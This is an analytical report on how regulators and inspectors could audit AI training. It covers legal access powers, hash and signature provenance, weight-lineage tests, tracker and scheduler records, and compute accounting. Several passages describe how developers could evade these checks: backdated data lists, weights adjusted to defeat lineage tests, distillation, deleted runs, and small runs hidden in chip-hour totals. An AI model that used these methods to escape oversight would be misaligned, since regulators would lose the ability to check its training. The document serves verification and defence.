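The EU has the widest powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reproduces the part of the AI Act that lists what providers of general-purpose models must document, including training methods, key design choices, data and compute. The documents are summaries, and the Commission's form recommends about 400 words for the whole training process. Officials see them only on request. The European Commission's *Article 91* also lets the Commission demand any additional information necessary to assess compliance, so it can obtain raw logs if they bear on a duty in the Act.

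If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* allows officials to evaluate the model itself, with access to source code. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds that access may extend to the weights, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that employees have. The regulation doesn't name training logs. An official could argue that it covers the experiment tracker because employees can open it, and a developer could answer that the tracker is not part of the model.

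The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

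The powers have two large gaps for a sentience inspector. The Act's definition excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market, and experiments on affect-like capacities would probably happen at that stage. Officials must also tie a request to a duty in the Act, and none of those duties concerns AI welfare. The closest wording is in the code's safety chapter, which lists "non-human welfare" among its examples of risks to consider, but the phrase may well refer only to animals.

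California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives officials only summaries. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists the developer's duties: publishing a safety framework, publishing a report before each release, sending risk assessments to the state's emergency office, and reporting critical safety incidents. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that the framework must also cover internal use of frontier models, so the law partly covers unreleased models. But the developer writes all these documents, and they concern catastrophes such as mass deaths.

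New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 in a form close to California's law, and it also relies on summaries. The version signed in December 2025 required large developers to keep safety-protocol documents for five years, show officials unredacted copies and hire an independent auditor every year, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Even that version covered safety protocols, not training logs. Legislators amended the Act in March 2026, so an inspector should check these duties against the final text. The state's financial regulator has broad power to make further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and could conceivably require more.

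California's training-data law, AB 2013, has no size threshold and applies to fine-tuning that materially changes a system. Developers must publish a summary covering 12 topics, including where the data came from and what the data does for the system (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law therefore covers small runs that compute thresholds miss, but only for systems available to the public. It does not provide access to the data or logs.

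Outside auditors may eventually get more access. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed embedding outside evaluators in frontier AI companies. At Anthropic, they would get access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. But such an invitation would not give a sentience inspector a right to raw logs. No standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, and what auditors need to see is still unsettled.

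### Trade secrets and small experiments

Developers object that training records contain their most valuable secrets. xAI has sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law compels speech, is too vague and takes trade secrets, and that even a partial account of its data sources could help rivals decide what to collect. The state replies that it wants only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. A federal judge refused to block the law in March 2026, and an appeals court heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI reported that the court had not ruled as of 28 November.

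The objection is stronger against raw logs than against summaries, since someone could copy a reward program or data recipe directly from the logs. But an inspector does not have to publish what a developer hands over. The EU's implementing regulation binds outside experts to confidentiality and requires the Commission to consider their security arrangements before it appoints them. Technical methods may also let an inspector check some facts without reading the files.

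Letting developers redact sensitive material is riskier. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators could publish their findings, and Anthropic could redact proprietary or security-sensitive material but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that redactions would be a political and commercial question. Under a sentience rule, the reward program is likely to be both proprietary and the best evidence of a breach. A developer should therefore be able to withhold it from the public but not from the inspector.

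The other complaint is that declarations take too much paperwork. If a laboratory starts 10,000 jobs a month and each declaration takes ten minutes, staff would spend nearly 1,700 hours a month on forms, the work of about ten full-time employees. The Commission spares developers some of this by leaving exploratory research, failed data experiments and the training of reward models, which score another model's outputs, out of its compute totals. A sentience rule cannot copy those exemptions, because it most needs to cover exploratory work and rewards. Automatic logging is a better answer. If 1 percent of the jobs are declarable and each needs half an hour of a person's time, the monthly total falls to 50 hours. Logging would be harder for university groups and hobbyists without a scheduler, and a regulator could excuse them from the one-line log while keeping the duty to declare.

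An overly broad duty would also hinder inspectors. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. The rule should therefore give inspectors the right to question whoever submitted a job, and the register should make that person easy to find.

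## Establishing where a checkpoint came from

The register entry for the invented Heron-7B fine-tune identifies its parent model, data and results by hash. An inspector can hash the files on the laboratory's servers and check which hashes are in the register. The inspector still needs a trustworthy record of how each matching file was made, and may have only the weights as evidence for a file that matches nothing.

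### What hashes, signatures and timestamps prove

The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any length into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash. Some developers already publish these hashes. For example, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, lists one for a weight file of its Pythia-2.8B language model. Hash functions become less secure over time, and researchers can now construct two different files with the same hash under MD5, an older function. A register that has to last ten years should therefore record which function was used and allow for a replacement.

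A digital signature connects a file to a person or organisation. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. For a trusted timestamp, an outside service receives a hash, adds the time and signs both.

A hash chain protects a log by including the previous entry's hash in each entry. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the value in entry 41. A developer that holds the whole log can hide the change by recalculating every later entry, so an outsider needs to keep a copy of a recent hash to detect it.

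A Merkle tree lets a developer commit to a long list with one hash and later prove that a particular item was in it. Suppose a run uses 1,048,576 batches (2²⁰). The developer hashes each batch, then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. After 20 rounds of pairing, one hash remains, called the root, and the developer lodges it with the regulator.

Later, the inspector asks for proof that batch 613,204 was on the list. The developer hands over the batch and 20 sibling hashes, one from each level of the tree. The inspector then:

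1. hashes the batch;
2. joins the result to the hash of batch 613,205 and hashes the pair, which gives item 306,602 on the next level;
3. joins that to item 306,603 and hashes the pair, which gives item 153,301 on the level above;
4. joins item 153,300 to that, with the sibling on the left this time because 153,301 is odd, and hashes the pair;
5. repeats this with the other 17 siblings and compares the final hash with the root.

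The sibling hashes take 640 bytes, whereas the full list of batch hashes would take about 34 megabytes. The inspector doesn't need to see any other batch. If the developer had substituted a different batch, the final hash would not match the root.

| Device | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one someone hashed earlier | Who made the file, when and how |
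| Digital signature | The holder of a particular key approved exactly these bytes | Whether the contents are true; whether someone stole the key |
| Trusted timestamp | The file existed by the stated time | How much older the file is |
| Hash chain | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since an outsider last kept a hash | Whether the entries were true; whether someone left events out |
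| Merkle tree | An item was on the committed list, at a particular position | Whether training used that item, or used others as well |

None of these methods proves that the training described in a record produced the checkpoint listed beside it. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, proposed a hash tree covering a whole run. Its leaves are the settings, the order of the data and the intermediate checkpoints, and its root is signed. The paper also describes how a developer could cheat by reporting an ordinary number of steps between two checkpoints when the run took many more, on undisclosed data. The hashes and the signature would still be valid, and only repeating the steps between those checkpoints would expose the false report.

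When the developer lodges a record also matters. Suppose a researcher trains a model on Monday with dialogues that teach it to report distress. On Friday the researcher writes a false list of customer-service transcripts, hashes it, signs it and obtains a timestamp. The hash, signature and timestamp all pass verification, because the list was already false when the researcher committed to it. A regulator can make this harder by requiring hashes of the data, code and settings before the first gradient step, and a hash of each checkpoint as soon as it is saved. The researcher would then have to invent the false list before training, and training on the listed data would still not produce those checkpoints.

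### A signed pipeline from data to checkpoint

Ordinary experiment trackers offer little of this protection because they typically provide only unauthenticated metadata, according to *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025). The paper's system, built at Intel Labs, produces signed records at each stage of a model's development. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, March 2026) proposes similar records for language models, along with a checkpoint control that refuses models without them. It presents a design and reports no experiments.

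The Heron-7B fine-tune would pass through such a pipeline in this order:

1. **Data.** The software hashes the files that contain the exam questions and the model's answers. Tan and colleagues would also record the dataset's version and the sampling policy, which determines how often the run draws on each part of the data.
2. **Parent model.** Atlas hashes the starting checkpoint like any other input. The list of training claims in the 2026 proposal has no separate entry for it, so a regulator that adopted the list should add one.
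3. **Code and environment.** The record contains the code commit, the configuration, the versions of the software libraries and the hash of the container image, a packaged copy of the environment in which the program runs.
4. **Settings.** These include the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and random seed. Tan and colleagues would store them as hashes. An inspector cannot read a setting from its hash, so the developer would have to keep the originals too.
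5. **The run.** The software notes the type of chip, the driver versions, the start and end times and a checksum of the training logs. Atlas runs the job inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine. The hardware measures the software it loads and signs the result.
6. **Output.** The software hashes the finished checkpoints and signs a record that joins these hashes to those of the inputs.

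Atlas also puts the hash of each input's signed record into the new record. An inspector who starts from the fine-tuned checkpoint can therefore follow the links back to the training of Heron-7B and then to its pretraining data. The records go into an append-only log built as a Merkle tree. To verify a model, the software checks the signatures and compares the files with their expected hashes. It then examines the evidence from the hardware about each run and traces the links as far back as the verifier wants.

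Tan and colleagues add a gate that checks these records before a model enters a trusted environment, such as a cluster for fine-tuning. The gate can allow, block or quarantine the model, and it logs each decision. The quarantine list would show an inspector looking for undeclared runs which models arrived without adequate records. But a developer could train and use a model on servers that have no gate.

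The evidence that such a pipeline works comes from small cases. Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas on fine-tuning BERT, an older and fairly small language model, and on a model that ranks search results. Atlas slowed training by less than 8 percent in these preliminary tests. The prototype relied on security features in Intel's central processors, and they say supporting graphics processors remains difficult. That limitation would matter a good deal in a real audit, because nearly all training of large models runs on graphics processors or similar chips.

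Atlas also assumes that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities and that whoever runs the log is honest, and it excludes physical attacks on the machines. Those assumptions are reasonable for a company that rents a server and distrusts the server's owner. They are less reasonable when a developer owns the data centre, because its staff can open the machines. At the least, an independent body should run the log.

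### The duplicate Pythia checkpoints

A recent mistake in *Pythia*, a well-known set of public models, shows how useful even plain hashing can be. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released 16 language models with 154 checkpoints each, so that researchers could study how models change during training. All 16 were trained on public data in the same order.

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, used eight checkpoints from each of six Pythia models to study when information inside a network starts to influence its output. Before the analysis, Xun's software hashed every weight file and required each model's checkpoints to have different hashes. Pythia-2.8B failed this check because files labelled as different training steps contained identical bytes. The files loaded normally and had plausible sizes, so simpler checks would have missed the problem, and a study of training over time would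 have treated the same weights as different stages of training.

Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, traced the error through five generations of uploads. The first two had no noticeable problems, but in the third, every checkpoint was a copy of a final checkpoint from the earlier uploads. In the fourth, all the checkpoints of the standard model were identical. The fifth repeated that fault in two file formats. In another format, each checkpoint of the standard model was a copy of the same step from a sister model, which was supposed to have been trained on deduplicated data. Nothing in Li's account suggests deception, and EleutherAI was fixing the files when Li wrote.

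A developer required to keep hundreds of intermediate checkpoints could make the same mistake, or could fill gaps with copies on purpose. Comparing hashes within one model catches repeated files but would miss the copies from the sister model, because those differ from step to step. An inspector should therefore compare each hash with every other hash in the register. The inspector should also insist on a modern hash function, because MD5, which Xun used for the study's audit log, is adequate against accidents but not against someone who deliberately constructs two files with the same hash.

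Hashes could not reveal one of the faults, because the repeated file in the fourth generation was not identical to any checkpoint of the sister model. But its weights were nearly the same as those of the sister's final checkpoint. Li compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and found a value above 0.99. For the intact standard and sister models in an earlier generation, it was about 0.45.

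### Comparing weights when the hash is no help

Quantisation, which rounds the weights to save memory, and pruning, which sets some of them to zero, both change a checkpoint's hash, as further training does. To find out whether an altered file came from a registered model, the inspector has to compare the weights themselves.

Plain cosine similarity works well on checkpoints that no one has altered to hide their origin, but it is easy to defeat. An engineer can shuffle the hidden units in a layer, which compute its intermediate numbers, and rearrange their connections to match without changing the model's output. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) shuffled the units of fine-tuned models from four families, and plain cosine similarity lost more than 93 percent of its signal.

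Their own test, published in August 2026, uses a quantity that shuffling does not affect. Most language models consist of residual blocks, each of which calculates a correction and adds it to the block's input. Within a block, one matrix of weights, *W*<sub>in</sub>, feeds the hidden units, and another, *W*<sub>out</sub>, carries their results back. The test multiplies them:

*M* = *W*<sub>out</sub> × *W*<sub>in</sub>

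Shuffling the units reorders the rows of one matrix and the columns of the other in the same way, so the product stays the same. But *M* alone cannot establish ancestry. Training gives residual networks in general a strong component along the identity matrix *I*, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, even when the networks are unrelated. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract that component:

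*R* = *M* − (tr(*M*) / *d*) × *I*

Here tr(*M*) is the sum of the numbers on the diagonal and *d* is the number of rows. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two models' *R* matrices, after pairing the blocks that match best. It is 1 for identical models and close to 0 for unrelated ones. To set a threshold, the inspector scores the reference model against several independently trained models and treats any model that scores above the highest of these as related.

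Thakur and Khoury tested this on 52 pairs of small networks and 45 pairs of language models with about 30 million weights each. In both sets, every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. Among the language models, quantised copies scored 0.999 and fine-tuned copies 0.98. The lowest score for a true descendant was 0.855, after pruning had removed 70 percent of the weights. No unrelated model scored above 0.004.

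They also compared the 7-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 with ten public models. Its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, another fine-tune, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta trained much further on code, scored only 0.336. The seven independent models all scored below 0.00005 according to the paper's text, although its table lists one at 0.0004. Both figures are far below CodeLlama's score.

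These results are less conclusive than the perfect separation suggests. The language-model test used only three independently trained starting models. With seven independent models for calibration, as in the Llama case, the lowest *p*-value the method can give (the chance of a result at least this strong if the models were unrelated) is one in eight. The score also requires two models with the same number of blocks and the same width.

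A determined developer might be able to beat the test. Thakur and Khoury adjusted the weights of a small network specifically to lower its score, and the score fell to the level of an unrelated network. The loss increased by only 1.5 percent, which a developer hiding a checkpoint's origin might accept. Nobody has shown whether the same attack works on a large language model with a similarly small increase in loss.

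*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) offers better control of false alarms. Its exact test relies on the arbitrary order of hidden units. Unit 17 in one model is no more likely to resemble unit 17 in a separately trained model than any other unit is, but fine-tuning leaves most units in place. The test finds each unit's closest counterpart in the other model and measures how well the two orders agree. This gives a valid *p*-value whatever data the models were trained on.

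The 21 models with the same architecture as the smallest Llama formed 210 pairs, of which 69 were related. The test identified all 69, including pairs with Llemma, a mathematics model trained on a further 750 billion tokens after Llama 2. It also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2.

An inspector who compares one file with 1,000 registered checkpoints should expect about ten false alarms at a *p*-value threshold of 1 in 100. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 1 percent. The related pairs passed at that threshold, with *p*-values too small for the computer to represent.

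Shuffling the units defeats the exact test, so Zhu and colleagues built a second version that matches the units twice, each time using a different set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. Anyone trying to hide a model's origin by shuffling would have to shuffle both sets in the same way. This version still detected related models after the researchers retrained a layer from scratch. It can also compare models of different sizes layer by layer, and they used it to work out which layers of Llama 3.1 Meta kept in the smaller Llama 3.2 models. Its results behaved like *p*-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models, but there is no proof that they always will.

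Neither method can distinguish a parent from a child or a sibling. Both compare weights, not behaviour, so if a developer trains a fresh network to imitate another model's answers (distillation), the copy counts as unrelated. In the small language models, distilled copies scored about 0.002. A developer could use distillation to move an affect-like capacity into a network with no visible ancestry, although they would have to declare the distillation as a training run.

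### Traces of the training order

The order of the training data also leaves a trace, because language models tend to remember examples from late in training slightly better than early ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test whether one model derives from another's training run. The test compares when each example appeared in the original run with the probability the suspect model assigns to it. If the developer shuffled the data and the suspect model is unrelated, the two should not be correlated.

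The correlation is tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. It used 100,000 tokens for models derived from Pythia and 5 million for those derived from OLMo, another open family. Of more than 40 fine-tuned models, all but six gave *p*-values of 10⁻⁸ or less. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged. One OLMo model still showed the correlation after training on another 2.3 trillion tokens, though the test then needed 256 million tokens of text.

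This method does not require the suspect model's weights, so an inspector could use it on a model available only through an online service. It does require a genuine record of the order of the training data, and many developers never log that order. A developer could falsely link a finished model to a declared run by measuring which examples the model assigns the highest probability and placing those last in an invented log. A Merkle root lodged before training would prevent this, because it fixes each batch's position.

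The same test revealed a probable error in Pythia's documentation. The other model in the duplicate-file case, pythia-2.8b-deduped, was described as trained on the deduplicated data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that its memorization matched the order of the standard data instead, with a *p*-value of 10⁻⁶⁰. Li then retrained short stretches on both datasets and got slightly closer to the published weights with the standard data, a result Li called convincing but not conclusive. The model's description was probably wrong even though the hashes of its files were valid.

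### An unregistered file on a server

Suppose an inspector at the Leeds data centre finds a 14-gigabyte file called "tmp_eval_3". The size fits a model of 7 billion weights stored at two bytes each. The file's hash is not in the register or the pipeline's log, and it matches no public model.

The inspector should first rule out harmless changes. The same weights saved in another format have a different file hash, so the inspector converts the registered checkpoints to the format of the unknown file and hashes them again. Laboratories also routinely quantise and prune models, so the inspector tries the same operations on the registered checkpoints. If either step reproduces the file exactly, the file is not evidence of an undeclared run. Otherwise, the inspector runs the lineage tests against every registered model of the same shape, and against several independent models for comparison.

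If the file scores 0.98 against Heron-7B, the independent models score near zero, and the exact test gives a negligible *p*-value, the inspector can conclude that the file and Heron-7B almost certainly share inherited weights. The usual explanation is that someone fine-tuned Heron-7B or one of its descendants. Two pretraining runs that began with the same random seed might also appear related, because they started from the same weights, so the inspector should check the seeds of other pretraining runs.

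The registered fine-tune, entry 2027-0318, would probably score highly too. To see whether the unknown file descends from it, the inspector can subtract Heron-7B's weights from both and compare the differences. If the unknown file contains most of the registered fine-tune's changes, it probably came from that checkpoint. If the changes have little in common, someone probably started again from Heron-7B. The training order could also help, since traces of a run's data should appear in its descendants but not in its parent.

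The inspector cannot tell from a match who changed the model, when or why. If Heron-7B is public, an employee may have downloaded a new version that an outsider trained. The inspector is still entitled to an explanation from the file's owner, and can check the scheduler's log for jobs that ended shortly before the file appeared.

A score of 0.3 is a partial match, far above the scores of independent models but well below that of an ordinary fine-tune. It could result from long further training, as with CodeLlama, from a merger with an unrelated model, or from the transfer of some layers into a new network. The layer-by-layer test of Zhu and colleagues can help distinguish these causes. If some layers match strongly and others not at all, someone has probably transplanted the matching layers. If the match is weaker across all layers, long training or a merger is more likely.

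These explanations also involve different amounts of computing. Training a 7-billion-weight model on another 100 billion tokens takes about 2,900 chip-hours, which should be visible in the cluster's accounts, while averaging two models takes minutes. The inspector can conclude that some of the weights came from Heron-7B, but should not name the method from the score alone.

**If the test finds no match**, the file may be a model that the laboratory pretrained from scratch without declaring it. It may equally be an outside model missing from the inspector's collection, a distilled copy, or a descendant of Heron-7B that someone altered to escape the test. A small add-on saved without its parent's weights would also show no match until the inspector combined it with the right parent.

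The inspector can record only that the origin is unknown, and should ask the owner for a download record or a training log. If the owner says the checkpoint came from a public repository, the inspector can fetch that version and compare hashes. If the owner has no explanation, the inspector should next check the accounts for unexplained compute use, because pretraining a model of this size would take tens of thousands of chip-hours.

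## Reconciling trackers, job schedulers and computing time

If nobody at the Leeds data centre can explain the model "tmp_eval_3", the inspector has to work out whether the laboratory's chips could have trained it. Most of the evidence is in experiment trackers and job schedulers. Neither was designed for inspections, so the inspector needs to know what each records by default and who can erase those records.

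### What trackers record and who can delete it

Weights & Biases (W&B) is a commercial tracker that researchers call from their training code. According to W&B's *Overview* of logging, it automatically collects chip utilisation, network traffic and whatever the program prints to the screen, but researchers must supply the settings and any data samples themselves. The same page says that W&B records the code commit if a setting called Code Saving is on, whereas W&B's *How can I save the git commit associated with my run?* describes this as automatic. An inspector can check which is correct by starting a test run at the laboratory. With Code Saving on, W&B also saves any uncommitted changes, which could reveal that someone altered the reward just before launch.

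W&B writes its data to a folder named "wandb" on the training machine before copying it to a server. In offline mode, the data stays in that folder until someone uploads it. Searching the machines for these folders may therefore reveal runs that never reached the server.

Under W&B's *Team settings*, ordinary members can delete only the runs they created, but administrators can delete any run. Members can also delete artifacts, which are stored files such as datasets and checkpoints. Users have seven days to restore a deleted run, according to W&B's *How can I recover deleted runs?*.

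Some traces of a run remain after it is deleted. W&B's *Delete runs* explains that nobody can reuse a run's ID, even after deleting the run. If an inspector finds an ID in an old email but no matching run, the developer can try to start a new run with that ID, and an error would suggest that the old one existed. The run's artifacts also remain unless the person who deleted the run chose to remove them too. Removed artifacts cannot be recovered, even by restoring the run.

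The audit log is better evidence of a deletion. W&B's *Track user activity with audit logs* describes entries that can give the time, the project, and the email and IP address of whoever deleted or edited a run. However, the log has no field for the run's ID, and the listed actions do not include creating a run. An inspector might learn that someone deleted a run from a project on 12 March, but not which run. The log does record the creation of artifacts, and the entry may include the artifact's hash. If a researcher saved a checkpoint as an artifact and later deleted it, the inspector may still be able to compare its hash with the register.

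On W&B's shared cloud service, only customers with an Enterprise plan get audit logs, and each request returns at most seven days of them. W&B advises customers who need to keep the logs for a fixed period to copy them to long-term storage. It also notes that organisations covered by the US health-privacy law must keep them for six years where nobody can alter or delete them. A regulator of AI training could impose a similar rule, but it would have to do so before the runs it wants to inspect.

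MLflow, a free tracker that laboratories can run on their own servers, stores a run's settings, metrics, start and end times and output files. The sample output in MLflow's *System Metrics* also includes the name of the program and the user, but the user there is "root", the administrator account, which does not identify a person. MLflow records the use of graphics processors only if an extra software package is installed and a setting is on, and any researcher can switch that setting off for a single run.

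MLflow requires users to log in only if an administrator switches that requirement on, and an administrator can switch it off again by restarting the server, according to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*. When it is on, anyone who creates an experiment automatically gets the right to delete its runs. MLflow also comes with a published default administrator password, so an inspector should find out whether the laboratory changed it before relying on any user name.

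MLflow deletes runs in two stages. The first only changes a run's status in the database from "active" to "deleted", as the blogger claudia explains. The second, a separate command called "mlflow gc", permanently removes the data and files, according to the documentation quoted in *how do you permanently delete an experiment in mlflow*. An inspector should therefore copy the database before anyone runs "mlflow gc". Databricks, which hosts a version of MLflow, keeps deleted runs for 30 days and has a filter that displays them.

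TensorBoard, a free program for plotting training curves, has the weakest protection. It reads files from an ordinary folder. Training programs only add to these files, but anyone with access to the folder can delete them. A reply in the forum thread *any way to clear the previous log in tensorboard?* recommends doing this to clear old results. Only backups or the storage system's logs would then show that the files had existed.

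### What schedulers record

Many research clusters use Slurm to schedule jobs. If administrators connect it to an accounting database, it records each job's number, user, machines, start and end times and exit status. The database counts graphics processors only if an administrator adds them to the list of tracked resources. Otherwise, an inspector has to infer the number of graphics processors from the machines a job occupied.

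How long these records last depends on the administrators' settings. By default, SchedMD's Slurm scheduler does not archive job records when it purges them. Nielsen (2018), in *Upgrading a slurm on a cluster, 17.02 --> 18.08*, discussed a configuration that purged job records after six months but kept an archive. Without that archive, an annual inspection of the cluster would find six months of job records missing.

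The job script, the list of commands a user submits, is more informative because it often names the training program and configuration file. Slurm stores job scripts in its database only if an administrator enables this, and version 26.05 added settings for purging them (Nielsen, 2026, *Purging of job_script and job_env from the database in 26.05*). A retention rule for schedulers should therefore explicitly cover job scripts.

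Slurm also numbers jobs in sequence. If the database contains jobs 884213 and 884215 but not 884214, the inspector can ask what happened to the missing one. W&B's default run IDs are random, so deleting a run leaves no gap in the IDs.

Kubernetes, which many companies use to run packaged programs on clusters, keeps much less history. By default it discards event records after an hour, and deleting a finished job removes it from the live system. Administrators can configure an audit log of every request, but they must do so in advance. A laboratory that trains on Kubernetes needs to send its job records to a separate store if it wants to prove what it ran last month.

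### Adding up the chip-hours

Scher and Thiergart use the term "compute accounting" for subtracting declared use from a data centre's total chip-hours. An inspector could do it in this order:

1. List every chip by serial number, with the dates on which it entered and left service. The scheduler's own list is not enough, because it omits any machine that staff never connected to it. Physical inspection and power readings can test the list.
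2. Add up the hours that each chip was in service.
3. Subtract training, using the scheduler's measured figures for declared runs and for those in the one-line log.
4. Subtract serving, which means answering users' requests. Request logs show how many tokens the models processed. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per weight, but chips often work inefficiently while generating text, so the estimate is rough.
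5. Subtract idle time and repairs. Repair tickets should match the dates on which the scheduler marked a machine as unavailable.
6. Explain the remainder, or record it as unexplained.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips and the inspector examines a 30-day month. The accounts might look like this:

| Item | Chip-hours |
|---|---:|
| Available: 10,000 chips × 720 hours | 7,200,000 |
| Declared training | 3,900,000 |
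| Other logged runs | 600,000 |
| Serving | 1,700,000 |
| Idle time | 350,000 |
| Repairs | 250,000 |
| **Total explained** | **6,800,000** |
| **Remainder** | **400,000** |

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the remainder could have supplied

400,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.8 × 10²³ operations

That is about the amount of computation used to train Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind presented in 2022. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, that comes to 5.9 × 10²³ operations. A gap of under 6 percent in one month's accounts is therefore enough to hide the training of a model that was among the most capable in the world in 2022. Such a training run would use about a seventeenth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

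The figure is an upper limit, and the inspector can reduce it by finding out which chips the missing hours fall on and when. The hours equal about 556 chips working all month. If the same 556 chips are unaccounted for every day, one large run is a plausible explanation. Someone would have had to stop and restart such a run constantly, on different machines, if the hours are instead brief gaps scattered across all 10,000 chips.

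The explained hours may also include overstated declarations, which are hard to spot. Pretraining Heron-7B takes about 58,000 chip-hours at the rate above. If the developer declared 70,000, its chips would have sustained only 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Poor engineering could easily explain that lower rate, but so could 12,000 hours spent on something else. Utilisation figures from a tracker do not show which happened, because the usual measure is only the share of time in which a chip was doing any work at all.

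To judge whether the declared rate is suspicious, the inspector needs to know how efficiently a given program could run on a given cluster. Baker and colleagues list how to estimate this as an open research problem in verification. Until someone solves it, the inspector can time a short stretch of the declared program on the same machines.

### Small runs disappear in the accounts

Training a model of 1 billion parameters (weights) on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. At the same rate, that is about 83 chip-hours, or ten and a half hours on one eight-chip server. The remainder in the example is enough for 4,800 such runs.

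Better bookkeeping would not reveal the hidden run. To notice 83 chip-hours among 7.2 million, the inspector would need accounts accurate to about one part in 86,000. If 10,000 eight-chip jobs each spend 30 seconds loading files before training starts, the loading alone uses about 670 chip-hours, eight times as much as the hidden run. A 5 percent error in the serving figure would be 85,000 chip-hours. The developer could also record the run as half a day's repair to one server.

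### Matching records in both directions

Comparing individual records can reveal runs too small to notice in the totals. Tracing forwards from the register tests whether a declaration is correct. The entry for the Heron-7B fine-tune lists job 884213, which ran on eight chips from 18:02 to 18:24. The inspector looks for that job in the scheduler, a tracker entry covering the same 22 minutes, and a checkpoint folder with files from that evening. If the developer rented the chips, the cloud bill should include them.

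To test completeness, the inspector traces backwards from every bill, job, checkpoint folder and tracker entry to the corresponding line in the register or the one-line log. This check would turn up the twenty-minute job that a researcher called "debug". The job used only three chip-hours, but it has a job number and may have left a 100-gigabyte checkpoint, which a real debugging job would rarely need.

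Matching records is easy if each one contains the job number. Databricks' *Track runs* describes a command that prints links from a job to its experiment and its MLflow run. Laboratories with separate systems can have their launch software write the scheduler's job number into the tracker. Without a shared number, the inspector has to match users, machines and times. An MLflow record helps because, according to Databricks, it includes start and end times in milliseconds and the location of the output folder.

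The type of mismatch suggests where to look next:

| What the inspector finds | What is missing | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud bill | Scheduler job | Chips rented outside the main cluster; the account holder |
| Scheduler job | Tracker entry | The job script, local log folders and the tracker's deletion log |
| Tracker entry | Scheduler job | The machine named in the entry, which may be a workstation or a rented server |
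| Checkpoint folder | Job and tracker entry | Download and copying records; the scheduler's retention settings |
| Register entry | Any of the other records | Whether the run took place at all, or the developer listed it to account for hours it used elsewhere |

A company that reserves chips for a year pays for them whether it uses them or not, so the bill proves only that the chips were available. An hourly bill shows when a machine was on, but not what it was running.

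Software can compare thousands of records in minutes, but following up the mismatches takes much longer. Suppose 600 of a month's 10,000 jobs match no other record. If the inspector investigates 60 of them at random, each hidden run among them has a one-in-ten chance of being selected. That would only just deter a developer facing a penalty nine times its gain, and only if the inspector recognised the violation when examining the run. The inspector should therefore begin with jobs that saved a checkpoint or read a large amount of data.

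Matching tracker, scheduler and computing-time records cannot reveal an undeclared run hidden inside a declared one. A developer could add forbidden data to a declared job, and all the job numbers, times and bills would still agree. The inspector has to test the training itself to detect this.

### Deleted tests in drug laboratories

Drug inspectors face a similar problem in laboratories that check medicines before sale. A chemist injects a sample into a chromatograph, which separates the ingredients so that software can measure each one. If the batch fails, a dishonest chemist can delete the result, retest until a sample passes, and report only the passing result. The reported test happened and its paperwork is in order, but the record omits the failed tests.

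US rules require drug laboratories to keep complete data from all the tests they use to show that a product meets its standards. For electronic records, the rules also require an audit trail, a time-stamped log of who created, changed or deleted each record. An inspector compares the trail with the reported results and looks for deleted tests, repeats without a documented reason, and injections labelled "trial" and left out of the official sequence, which are similar to training jobs labelled "debug".

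Requiring a log is of little use if nobody reads it, and the consequences can be severe. In 2005 Able Laboratories, a maker of generic drugs in New Jersey, recalled all its products and went bankrupt after it emerged that staff had replaced failing results with passing ones. Inspectors criticised its quality department for, among other things, not reviewing the audit trails.

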